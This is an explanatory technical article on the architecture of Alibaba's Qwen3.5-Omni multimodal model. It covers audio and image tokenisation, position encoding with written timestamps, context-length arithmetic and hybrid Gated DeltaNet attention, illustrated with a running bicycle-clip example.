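# Qwen3.5-Omni: Architecture and Training Data

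## What Qwen3.5-Omni is and what a reader needs to know first

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It accepts text, images, sound and video, alone or mixed, and answers in text and speech. Alibaba announced it on 30 March 2026. Most of what outsiders know about how it was built comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, published in April 2026.

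Suppose someone's bicycle has started to slip and click. They film the back wheel for twenty seconds while turning the pedals, ask aloud "what's wrong with it?" and send the clip to a system. A moment later it answers aloud, perhaps saying that one link of the chain is stiff and jumps over the teeth each time it comes round. To do this, the system has to pick the question out of the soundtrack, connect "it" with the bicycle in the picture, match the click to the moment the chain jumps, and compose and speak a reply.

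### One model or a chain of programs

Developers can build such an assistant from separate programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the question, a language model that accepts images uses the transcript and some frames to write an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. This lets developers test or replace each program without changing the others. Because the programs pass text to each other, anyone investigating a wrong answer can also check the transcript to see whether the recogniser got the question right.

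A transcript holds only words, so the click and the owner's tone of voice are lost before the language model starts work. If the speech recognizer writes "change" instead of "chain", the later programs work from the wrong word. Each program in a simple pipeline also waits for the one before it, so the delays add up.

A single model can use the picture, the click and the question together when it composes the answer. However, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on the previous model in the series, notes that models of this kind often get better at one medium while getting worse at another. The team reports avoiding this problem by mixing the media from an early stage of training. Partway through training Qwen3.5-Omni, the team found a different weakness. The model answered spoken questions clearly worse than the same questions typed, so the team added a training stage to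 narrow the gap. A chain mostly avoids that problem because its language model receives the question as text either way.

Although Qwen3.5-Omni is described as a single model, it contains two main networks. The Thinker takes in the clip and writes the answer as text. The Talker turns that text, together with the context of the conversation, into speech. The team kept this text step on purpose. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* explains that it lets an outside program, such as a safety filter or a search tool, change the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. There is no such text step on the input side, so if the bicycle's owner gets a strange answer, there is no transcript to show whether the error was in the listening or the reasoning.

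### The machinery underneath

A model of this kind works on a sequence of tokens, each of which represents a piece of text, a slice of sound or a patch of an image. Qwen3.5-Omni's text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of about 250,000 entries, mostly words and fragments of words. Sound and pictures arrive as raw signals, so a separate network called an encoder first converts them into lists of numbers that can go in the same sequence as text. Qwen3.5-Omni has one encoder for sound and one for images and video. After encoding, the bicycle clip is one long sequence of tokens in which pieces of the picture alternate with pieces of the soundtrack.

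The row then passes through a transformer, the stack of layers that nearly all large language models are built around. A typical layer moves information between tokens and also processes each token separately.

Attention does the first job. For every token, an ordinary attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Tokens with larger weights therefore contribute more to the result. When the model processes the "it" in the owner's question, large weights on the image patches that show the chain would add information about the chain's appearance to the result for that word.

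The Thinker generates its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the input and the tokens generated so far. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so an answer of sixty tokens takes sixty runs. This is useful in conversation because the Talker can start on the first words while the Thinker is still generating the later ones.

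The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same between runs, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token, and ordinary attention rereads all of it at every step. This rereading matters little for a twenty-second clip but becomes a serious burden for a recording of several hours, and much of what is new in Qwen3.5-Omni's network is there to reduce it.

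Most of the model's parameters are usually in the part of the layer that does the second job, processing each token separately. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In a mixture of experts (MoE), the designers divide this part of the layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a sibling of Qwen3.5-Omni that handles text and images, has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them, or about 4%, for any one token. This reduces computation but not storage. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, lists the published files at 807 gigabytes, which is about two bytes per parameter. A server has to keep all the parameters available because the router may send the next token to different experts.

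### From Qwen2.5-Omni to Qwen3.5-Omni

The Qwen team introduced the split into Thinker and Talker in March 2025 with its first Omni model. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares the Thinker to a brain and the Talker to a mouth. The team separated them because training one network to produce both text and speech could make the two tasks interfere with each other.

The first Talker received both the words of the answer and the Thinker's internal representations, the lists of numbers from which the Thinker had produced those words. The team reasoned that a voice that starts before the sentence is finished needs the representations as a hint of where the sentence is going, so that it can say "I'm afraid the frame is cracked" in the right tone from the first word. It also needs the words themselves, they explained, because the representations mostly encode meaning, and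 "bike" and "bicycle" mean nearly the same thing but sound different.

This first model was small, at 7 billion parameters, and Alibaba published its weights. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights*, it accepted up to three minutes of audio or forty seconds of video per file.

Qwen3-Omni followed in September 2025. Both the Thinker and the Talker became mixtures of experts, and the accepted length of a recording rose to 40 minutes. The team also took back part of its earlier argument. The new Talker no longer received the Thinker's representations of text, on the ground that for text the words alone carry practically the same information. It kept the representations of sound and image, which matter when, say, a spoken translation should preserve the original speaker's manner. Alibaba again published the weights, this time under the permissive Apache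 2.0 licence, and the team listed the size of every part:

| Part | What it does | Parameters in Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder (AuT) | turns sound into tokens for the Thinker | 650 million |
| Vision encoder | turns images and video frames into tokens | 540 million |
| Thinker | reads the input, writes the text answer | 30 billion, 3 billion active |
| Talker | produces the first code of each slice of speech | 3 billion, 0.3 billion active |
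| MTP module | fills in the remaining codes of the slice | 80 million |
| Code2Wav | turns the codes into a sound wave | 200 million |

Qwen3-Omni's parts add up to about 34.5 billion parameters, so the "30B" in its full name, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, covers only the Thinker. Qwen3.5-Omni has the same six parts, but the table of them in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't include parameter counts.

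The team names five technical upgrades over Qwen3-Omni:

1. The Thinker and the Talker now use hybrid attention, which combines ordinary attention layers with layers whose memory stays the same size however long the input gets.
2. The model can take in up to 256,000 tokens at once, enough by the team's count for more than ten hours of audio or about 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second.
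3. The Talker describes each slice of speech with several codes at once, so the system can turn a slice into sound as soon as it is complete.
4. A rule called ARIA keeps text and speech in step while the Talker is speaking.
5. Speech recognition now covers 113 languages and dialects, and speech output covers 36.

The third item is hard to count as an upgrade over Qwen3-Omni. The team had already announced several codes per slice and immediate synthesis from a single slice as novelties of Qwen3-Omni, and it writes elsewhere in the 2026 report that the new model keeps this representation. The fifth item conflicts with the report's abstract, which gives only 10 languages for speech output. That was the figure for Qwen3-Omni and is probably a leftover. The body of the report names 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects, 36 in total.

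### Release, versions and missing weights

Alibaba announced three versions at launch, Plus, Flash and Light, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*. The April report describes and gives test results for only Plus and Flash, of which Plus is the larger. Alibaba Cloud's current product documentation, *Omni-modal overview*, also lists Plus and Flash but not Light. Neither Plus nor Flash has a "thinking mode", in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and the name Thinker doesn't refer to one.

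Customers use the model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to Alibaba's servers. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *Qwen-Omni*, included sample code for the Plus version by 31 March, the day after the announcement. Qwen3.5-Omni is still available, although a successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, came out in September 2026. Alibaba Cloud now recommends the newer series for live conversation and text answers, and Qwen3.5-Omni for uploaded files that need a spoken reply, such as the bicycle clip.

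The team writes that Qwen3.5-Omni scales to "hundreds of billions of parameters", but doesn't give an exact count or a breakdown by part, or say which version the phrase describes. In its tests of text and image skills, the team compares Omni-Plus with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, and it describes such comparison models as being the same size. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B identifies Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version of that model, so a reasonable guess is that Omni-Plus has a Thinker with roughly 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The team gives less information about Flash, mentioning only a "substantial scale difference" between it and Omni-Plus.

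Published weights would settle the matter, since anyone could count them, but Alibaba released neither weights nor a licence with Qwen3.5-Omni, and no later release is known as of 5 December 2026. Alibaba still publishes weights for other models. Those of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B have been open since February, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported another release on 4 December. 杨 (2026), in *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-Jev模型*, describes an open audio model built on the Qwen3.5 family, Qwen-Audio-Jev, which came out with its weights on 30 November and returns judgements and scores about recordings instead of conversation. Alibaba had also kept flagship models closed before. DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* noted that the company's Max series had always been closed. In March 2026, the Omni series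 became closed too.

Outsiders can still use the API to rerun public benchmarks, try the bicycle clip with and without its soundtrack, and time how long the voice takes to start, though that time includes network delay and any queue on Alibaba's side. They cannot inspect the model's internals to count the experts or see how many layers use each kind of attention. They also cannot change one part, such as the ARIA rule, retrain the model, and measure the effect on its speech, which is the experiment that would reveal the most about the design. Readers therefore depend on the team's own account of what each of the five upgrades contributes.

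The team states that Qwen3.5-Omni can handle more than ten hours of audio, but Alibaba Cloud limits it to three hours, so customers cannot test the claim with a ten-hour recording. Open weights would let anyone run that test on their own hardware. To learn what went into the 100 million hours of audio-visual training material, outsiders would still need the data or a proper description of it.

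## How sound, pictures and video reach the Thinker

The number of tokens per second of sound determines whether ten hours of audio can fit into Qwen3.5-Omni. The audio encoder sets this number before the Thinker runs. Ten seconds of the bicycle clip's soundtrack are enough to show the calculation.

### From sound wave to tokens

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples. The system first converts every recording to 16,000 samples a second, so ten seconds become 160,000 numbers. This rate preserves frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, enough for speech but not for the highest overtones of music.

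Single samples contain little information about what made a sound, so the system computes a mel spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of pitch is at each moment. It takes 25 milliseconds of sound, measures the strength of 128 bands, moves forward by 10 milliseconds and measures again. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly like the resolution of human hearing. Each 25-millisecond window holds 400 samples. MaxText, an open-source Google library that includes code for Qwen3-Omni's input, also uses 400. For ten seconds of sound, the chart has about 1,000 columns of 128 numbers each.

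Four convolution blocks then shorten the chart. A convolution moves a small filter across it and computes a weighted sum at each position. If the filter moves two columns at a time, the result is half as long. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives only the total reduction, which is 16-fold, but halving the length four times would produce it. For example, 1,000 columns would become 500, then 250, then 125, then about 62.

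In the attention layers that follow, each of these 62 positions takes in information from the positions around it, so the slice with the middle of the word "wrong" can use information from the slices that hold its beginning and end. The layers output 6.25 tokens for each second of sound, so each token covers 160 milliseconds. A small adapter network then converts the tokens into the form that the Thinker's layers accept.

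This encoder is one half of a network called AuT, short for Audio Transformer. The other half, a decoder, produced text from the encoder's output during training. The team trained AuT on 40 million hours of audio and used mistakes in the text to correct the encoder. Qwen3.5-Omni uses only the encoder.

### Half as many tokens as before

Qwen3-Omni's encoder shortened the chart only by a factor of eight, which gave 12.5 tokens a second, or 125 for the same ten seconds. At that rate, ten hours of sound would need 450,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni accepts only 262,144, so the ten-hour claim depends on the new, lower rate. The lower rate also reduces computation. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so halving the number of tokens cuts the comparisons to about a quarter.

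Using one token for every 160 milliseconds of audio probably loses some detail about timing. In fast speech, that span can contain two or three separate speech sounds, and two clicks of a bicycle chain a tenth of a second apart can fall into the same token. The encoder can still keep both clicks, because an audio token is a long list of numbers that can describe what happens within its slice. But each list now has to summarise 16 columns of the chart instead of eight, and the team doesn't say how long the list is.

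The published scores suggest that the audio tokens preserve spoken words. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read English audiobooks, the team reports that the Plus version gets about 1.1% of words wrong in the clean recordings and 2.2% in the harder ones. These scores don't isolate the effect of the token rate, since the team also doubled the encoder's training audio and changed the Thinker. The team doesn't report a fair comparison, in which two trained encoders differ only in their token rate.

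There is less evidence on the timing of other sounds. SongFormBench, a test of song structure, includes a score for finding the boundaries between sections to within half a second. Plus scores 72.9 on one of its two song collections, against 46.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But half a second is about three tokens, so the test would not detect imprecise timing within a single token. In a sample lyrics transcript from Alibaba Cloud's launch-day guide, one line starts at 12.680 seconds, a quarter of the way through a token. The model can evidently write times finer than its token spacing, but the guide doesn't measure how accurate they are.

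### One encoder for live and recorded sound

The encoder has to handle both live conversation and uploaded files. In a live conversation, it should process each stretch of sound only once, as soon as it arrives, so that the system can store the result. With an uploaded file, the whole recording is already available, so the encoder can use more of the sound before and after an unclear word.

The size of the attention window, the stretch of sound within which positions can exchange information, controls this trade-off. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes training with windows that varied from one to eight seconds, which would be about 6 to 50 tokens at the new rate. The encoder can finish a block of sound after one second with the shortest window. Longer windows give it more context but make it wait longer for a complete block.

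Varying the window size during training lets the same weights handle both uses. An encoder trained with only one size would probably work worse at any other. The team kept this method for Qwen3.5-Omni but doesn't report the new range of window sizes or scores for short and long windows. Even eight seconds is short compared with a meeting or a lecture, so the Thinker has to make any connection between sounds that are minutes apart.

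### Text and pictures

Typed text takes a simpler route through the tokenizer, which divides it into tokens using byte-level byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, the designers start with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. They then repeatedly merge the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary. Common words end up as single tokens, while a rare name is split into several. Since every text consists of bytes, the tokenizer can handle any script.

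Qwen3.5-Omni uses the Qwen3.5 tokenizer, which has about 250,000 entries, compared with roughly 150,000 for Qwen3-Omni. The team reports that this makes encoding and decoding 10–60% more efficient in most languages. If this means that each token covers 10–60% more text, the same passage needs 9–38% fewer tokens, and the Thinker takes fewer steps to write an answer. At each step, though, it has to choose among about 100,000 more candidates.

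Qwen3.5-Omni uses the vision encoder from Qwen3.5 for pictures. The team lists the encoder's architecture as SigLIP2, a Google design for matching images with text. The vision encoder in Qwen3-Omni also started from SigLIP2.

The basic unit is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. According to *Qwen3_5VideoConverter*, a documentation page for the open-source machine-learning library Keras, the Qwen3.5 software merges patches two across and two down, so one token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A 720p picture (1280 by 720 pixels) therefore takes about 900 tokens. Alibaba Cloud's current guide uses the same 32-by-32 unit for billing and gives a default limit of 1,280 tokens per image, or about 1.3 million pixels. The service shrinks a 12-megapixel phone photo to fit, unless the customer switches on a high-resolution option that raises the limit to 16,384 tokens. A photo of a hairline crack in a bicycle frame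 may need that option, because the crack can disappear when the image shrinks.

In video, the software also pairs up frames, so each token covers the same 32-by-32 square in two successive frames. This halves the number of tokens and gives each one a little information about movement.

The team samples frames at what it calls a dynamic rate, chosen to preserve as much of the video as possible while keeping it aligned with the sound, but doesn't publish the rule for choosing the rate. Alibaba's billing code assumes two frames a second for short clips, which would give 40 frames for the twenty-second bicycle video. At this rate, a chain jump that takes a tenth of a second will often fall between two frames. The soundtrack has no such gaps, so the click may be the best evidence of when the chain jumped.

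Under the billing rules, a 720p version of this clip is scaled down to 1056 by 576 pixels and takes 11,882 visual tokens, while its soundtrack takes about 125 audio tokens. Visual tokens outnumber audio tokens by roughly 95 to one, so the lower audio rate makes little difference to a video's total token count.

### Giving every token a place in time

After encoding, the Thinker has to match sounds with the pictures they belong to. Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Many use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the token's position multiplied by a rate fixed for that pair. Position then affects the product of a query and a key only through the difference between their positions, so the same query and key give the same product at positions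 50 and 44 as at 150 and 144. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish close neighbours, while others rotate slowly and register long distances.

A single position number is enough for text but awkward for video, where a patch has a row, a column and a moment. The Omni models use a variant called TM-RoPE, which gives each token three numbers, for time, height and width:

- A text token has the same number in all three places, so for text the method works like ordinary RoPE.
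- An audio token also has three equal numbers, and the number rises by one for every 160 milliseconds.
- All the tokens of a still image share one time number, and differ in height and width.
- A video frame has rows and columns like a still image, and takes its time number from the moment at which it appears.

Suppose the chain clicks eight seconds into the clip. Each time step is 160 milliseconds, so the sound of the click and the frame from the same moment are both 50 steps after the start. They can be thousands of places apart in the sequence, but they have the same time number, which links them. When a different kind of input follows, its numbering starts one above the highest number so far, so a typed question after the clip doesn't share a position with a frame.

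Time, height and width have to share the available rotation rates. An earlier version of the method gave time the 16 fastest rates, which helped with small local changes but made it harder to handle sequences longer than those in training. Qwen3-Omni spreads the rates more evenly, with 24 for time and 20 each for height and width, and mixes fast and slow rates in all three. The Qwen3.5-Omni paper doesn't specify whether the newer model keeps these numbers.

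Qwen2.5-Omni kept sound and picture together by cutting the input into two-second blocks. Since Qwen3-Omni, the models have used the time numbers instead, so a live stream can continue for any length of time.

### Why the team added written timestamps

The time numbers cause a problem in long videos. If the system samples one frame a second, successive frames are 6.25 steps apart, and their time numbers run roughly 0, 6, 12, 19, 25. Audio tokens fill the numbers in between, which picture tokens skip. An hour of video covers 22,500 steps, however few frames the system samples. The team found that such large, sparse numbers made the model worse at understanding connections over long stretches of time. It doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that many of the distances between frames in a long video were rare or absent in training.

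The gaps also change with the frame rate, from about three steps at two frames a second to about one and a half at four. To learn all these patterns, the model needs many training videos spread evenly over different frame rates, which the team says are expensive to prepare.

The lower audio rate already helps a little by halving the gap between frames. Frames one second apart are now separated by 6.25 time steps, down from 12.5 in Qwen3-Omni, where each step was 80 milliseconds.

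The main remedy is to insert the time in seconds, as ordinary text, before each group of picture tokens. The Thinker might receive something like "8.0 seconds" and then the picture tokens for that moment, though the team doesn't show the exact format. In audio, the system inserts these timestamps at random intervals.

RoPE encodes the distance between tokens, so the model has to infer the time since the start of the clip from those distances. A written timestamp gives that time directly, in words and digits the model has already learned from text. If the bicycle's owner asks when the chain first slips, the Thinker can find the relevant frame and copy the time next to it. The frame rate also matters less, because "8.0 seconds" is written the same way whether the previous frame was half a second or two seconds earlier.

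These timestamps take up space in the context. A short one might need eight tokens, which would add less than 1% to a pair of 720p frames with about 900 tokens, and about 5% to small frames with 150 tokens each. The team calls the increase slight and says the model perceives time more precisely in return, but it publishes no comparison of the model with and without timestamps.

It is less clear whether Qwen3.5-Omni still uses the old method. Its report presents the timestamps as a remedy for time numbers tied to the clock, but also says the model applies TM-RoPE, with one number for every 160 milliseconds and video frames numbered by their actual times. The most direct reading is that the model uses both. The large gaps between frames would then remain, and the timestamps would make up for them. However, much of the TM-RoPE description repeats the Qwen3-Omni report almost word for word, with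 80 milliseconds changed to 160, so some of it may be out of date. The model's code would settle the question, but Alibaba hasn't published it.

### What fits into 262,144 tokens

The "256k" context is 262,144 tokens, the length of the longest sequences in pretraining. NVIDIA lists the same native length for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the related text-and-image model. At 6.25 audio tokens a second, ten hours of sound take 225,000 tokens, which leaves 37,144 for the question, the answer and the timestamps. If a timestamp takes eight tokens, one every ten seconds would use 28,800. The claimed capacity of more than ten hours is therefore arithmetically possible, but it leaves little room for the question and answer.

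The team claims that the model can process 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame a second. A 720p frame needs about 900 tokens, so encoding all 400 frames separately would take about 360,000 tokens, more than the 262,144-token context can hold. The video fits because the encoder merges frames in pairs, and 200 pairs at 900 tokens each take about 180,000 tokens. The soundtrack adds 2,500, which leaves about 80,000 tokens free.

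A 400-second video doesn't fill the full context, so something else probably set that limit. It may be the cap in the billing code, which limits the visual part of a video to 180,224 tokens, or almost exactly 400 seconds at 450 tokens a second.

The table compares these cases with the longest inputs Alibaba's API accepts. It leaves out timestamps, and the rows for the bicycle clip and the hour of video follow the billing code.

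| Input | Visual tokens | Audio tokens | Share of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle clip, 20 seconds | 11,882 | 125 | 5% |
| 720p video, 400 seconds at one frame a second | 180,000 | 2,500 | 70% |
| 720p video, one hour under the API's caps | 156,674 | 22,500 | 68% |
| Audio, three hours | 0 | 67,500 | 26% |
| Audio, ten hours | 0 | 225,000 | 86% |

An hour of video fits because the service reduces both the size and the number of frames. Under the billing code, 720p frames stay at 1056 by 576 pixels in videos up to about four minutes and forty seconds long. In longer videos, all frames shrink so that the total stays under the cap. At about 17 minutes, the number of frames reaches its own limit of 2,048, and the gaps between frames grow in videos longer than that.

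For a one-hour video, the system takes a frame every 1.76 seconds and shrinks it to 544 by 288 pixels. Each token then covers about 75 by 80 pixels of the original frame. This is enough to follow the scenes of a lecture or a film, but a stiff chain link would probably be invisible.

Customers can also lower the resolution with the max_pixels setting. For a quick and cheap review, the Chinese edition of Alibaba Cloud's guide recommends 230,400 pixels a frame (640 by 360). By the billing formula, this reduces a four-minute 720p video from about 143,000 visual tokens to about 53,000. For closer work, the guide recommends 921,600 to 2,073,600 pixels a frame and much shorter clips: up to four minutes for detailed labelling and up to two minutes for scenes with several speakers. It advises splitting long videos when fine detail is needed. For audio with several speakers, it recommends no more than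 a minute. These recommendations indicate practical limits better than the maximum lengths do.

The three-hour audio limit has a different cause, because three hours of audio fill only about a quarter of the context. The successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, has a one-million-token context, enough for about 40 hours of audio, but Alibaba Cloud still limits it to three. The company gives no reason, though cost, processing time or weaker answers on long recordings could all contribute.

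Alibaba bills input audio at 7 tokens per second, 12% more than the encoder's actual rate of 6.25. The difference may be due to rounding, or the extra tokens may cover the timestamps.

Alibaba Cloud's overview of models that accept images lists a context of only 64k for qwen3.5-omni-plus, the API's name for the Plus version, which is inconsistent with the rest of the documentation. By the calculations above, neither three hours of audio nor the hour of video that the same entry allows would fit into 64k. Either the 64k figure is wrong or out of date, or the service compresses its input further than the billing rules indicate.

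A customer may be able to test the longer claim by splitting a ten-hour recording into four parts, sending them in one request, and asking about something in the first few minutes. The Chinese guide allows up to 2,048 audio files per request, but it doesn't specify whether the three-hour limit applies to each file, as this test would require, or to all of them together.

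## The hybrid mixture-of-experts network inside both parts

The Qwen team calls the network inside Qwen3.5-Omni a "Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts". "Hybrid" refers to its two kinds of attention layer. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* states that both the Thinker and the Talker use this design, which the team introduced with Qwen3.5. The exception is the Talker's small MTP module, which sends every token through all of its parameters.

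The team hasn't published the network's dimensions. The closest published configuration is for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a related open text-and-image model that is probably about the same size as Omni-Plus. The Omni model may differ from that configuration in any detail.

### Why ordinary attention gets expensive

For the token at position t, an ordinary attention layer computes the output

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, with wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

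Here qₜ is the current token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The sums run over all tokens up to t. The exponential function, exp, magnifies differences between the products, so one token with a closely matching key can receive nearly all the weight.

This allows exact lookup. Suppose a mechanic reads out a bicycle's frame number at the start of a three-hour workshop recording, and someone asks for it at the end. The keys and values for those few seconds are still unchanged in the KV cache, so the layer can put almost all its attention weight on them.

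However, a full-attention layer must store a key and a value for every token, so its cache grows in proportion to the length of the input. Each layer of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. In a full-attention layer, 32 query heads share two keys and two values per token, each with 256 numbers. Every token therefore adds 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 numbers to that layer's cache.

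### A memory that stays the same size

Linear attention removes the exponential and the division, so the output becomes a plain sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. The layer can then add up the key-value pairs once, before it knows the query, and keep only the total:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, with oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The memory, S, is a table of numbers. The product vₜ kₜᵀ is a table of the same size, made by multiplying each entry of the value by each entry of the key. The layer reads from the memory by multiplying S by a query. S stays the same size however many tokens the layer adds.

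For example, suppose the key k stands for "the gear the bicycle is in" and has length one, and the value is a single number. The rider starts in third gear, so the layer stores 3, and reading with k returns 3. Then the rider shifts to fifth, and the layer stores 5 under the same key. The memory now holds 3 + 5, so reading with k returns 8 instead of 5.

The delta rule fixes this by reading before it writes. The layer looks up what the memory already holds under the key, subtracts that from the new value, and adds only the difference:

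Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

In the toy case, the memory returns 3, the difference is 2, and with βₜ = 1 the new content is 5. The number βₜ sets how strongly the layer writes. A value of 0.5 would move the content halfway, to 4.

One weakness remains. The delta rule corrects one association at a time, so it cannot quickly clear a memory full of material that no longer matters, such as the previous scene of a film. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a gate that shrinks the entire memory before each write. Their gated delta rule, which the Qwen3.5 family uses, is

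Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

- Sₜ₋₁ and Sₜ are the memory before and after token t. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, each DeltaNet layer has 64 such memories, each with 128 by 128 numbers.
- kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value, written as columns of numbers. The raised ᵀ turns a column into a row.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The expression in brackets erases what the memory holds under kₜ, to the degree that βₜ sets.
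- βₜ, between 0 and 1, is the writing strength.
- αₜ, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the old memory that survives the step.

Suppose the memory also holds 7 under an unrelated key when the rider changes gear. With αₜ = 0.9 and βₜ = 1, the gear key returns 5 after the update and the other key returns 6.3. With αₜ = 1, the formula is the plain delta rule, and the other key still returns 7. With αₜ near 0, the layer erases nearly everything stored earlier.

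The layer computes αₜ and βₜ from each token, so it can keep its memory during a steady passage and clear it when the scene changes. Small differences in αₜ matter over long recordings. If αₜ stays at 0.999, a stored value falls by half after 693 tokens, or less than two minutes of sound. To keep half of it for an hour, αₜ would have to average about 0.99997.

Before these steps, a short convolution blends each token's query, key and value with those of the tokens just before it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses AI hardware, lists the convolution's width in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as four tokens, which would cover 0.64 seconds of sound at the Omni model's token rate.

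### What a fixed memory loses

At most 128 keys with 128 entries each can be entirely unrelated to each other, meaning that every pair has a dot product of 0. Beyond that number, some keys must overlap, and writing under one changes what the layer returns for those it overlaps with. For example, if two keys have a dot product of 0.5 and the layer uses the delta rule to store 3 under the first and then 5 under the second, the second correctly returns 5, but the first now returns 4.75. Ten hours of sound would bring 225,000 tokens to each memory. The information is spread across many heads and layers, but a table of fixed size can't keep every detail of an input that keeps growing.

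Yang and colleagues measured the effect in three networks, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text. DeltaNet has the delta rule but no gate, Mamba2 has a gate but no delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet has both. In each test, the network reads a long text with one item hidden in it and must recall that item at the end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

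| Hidden item and surrounding text | Length in tokens | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key in repetitive filler | 8,000 | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in real essays | 4,000 | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in real essays | 2,000 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Long random identifier in real essays | 4,000 | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Repetitive filler contains little else to store, so forgetting only does harm, and DeltaNet, which has no gate, does best. Real essays fill the memory with material that might matter, and DeltaNet cannot clear it. Across both cases, the combined rule does far better than either part alone. It still fails on nearly three quarters of the random identifiers at 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of eleven minutes of sound. The networks were trained on texts of that length, so unfamiliar length doesn't explain the failure. Like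 those identifiers, a frame number is arbitrary and impossible to reconstruct from its surroundings.

A network the size of Qwen3.5 has many more memories than these small ones, so it should forget less. The team still kept some ordinary attention.

### One full-attention layer in four

Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists 60 layers in 15 groups of four. Each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, so the network has 45 layers with a fixed-size memory and 15 with a growing cache. The DeltaNet layers add compressed information about all the tokens so far to each token's representation, and the full-attention layers can also look up any individual earlier token.

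The pattern comes from an earlier Qwen design. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* describes linear attention as fast but weak at recall, and standard attention as compute-intensive. It reports that a three-to-one mix of the two consistently beat networks that used only one kind.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to examine the ratio of linear to full-attention layers. They combined each of six kinds of linear layer with full attention at ratios from 24:1 to 3:1, and also trained versions with no full attention. General language scores moved by less than one per cent across the ratios, but recall changed a great deal. On RULER, a set of long-text retrieval tests, the purely linear models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, while a full transformer scored about 0.42. At 3:1, most of the hybrids came close to the transformer's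 score or passed it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that recall levels off around that ratio. But they tested nothing between 3:1 and full attention, so a 2:1 mix might have scored higher. Their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, 1/64 the length of Qwen3.5-Omni's.

The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports a larger comparison of three versions of a 28-layer, 25-billion-parameter model based on the Qwen3.5 architecture. One version used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, with Gated DeltaNet in the remaining layers of one and sliding-window attention, limited to the latest 128 tokens, in those of the other. All three were trained on 480 billion tokens.

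Averaged over nine text benchmarks, the DeltaNet hybrid scored 53.8, the sliding-window hybrid 51.2 and the full-attention model 49.9. The DeltaNet version beat full attention on every benchmark except a coding test, which suggests that the DeltaNet layers improve performance as well as saving money. The team cautions that the results don't show which component caused each improvement. The benchmarks also mostly use short texts, where exact recall over a long distance hardly matters.

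For long texts, the best evidence comes from the finished successor, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has the same three-to-one pattern. A version with ordinary full attention in every fourth layer scored 99.8% on RULER at lengths between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. On a harder test with eight similar hidden passages, it scored 94.2% at 256,000 tokens but only 30.7% at 512,000. The model trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, so the drop may be due more to the unfamiliar length than to the layer pattern. One full-attention layer in four appears to be enough for text up to the length that Qwen3.5-Omni accepts. Nobody has published an equivalent test for audio, such as finding the frame number in a recording.

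In Qwen3.5's design, a quarter of the layers use full attention, and the number of comparisons in those layers still grows with the square of the input length. In the successor, the team replaced the full-attention layers with a sparse version that reads at most about 2,000 selected tokens at each step, evidently because full attention had become a burden at a million tokens.

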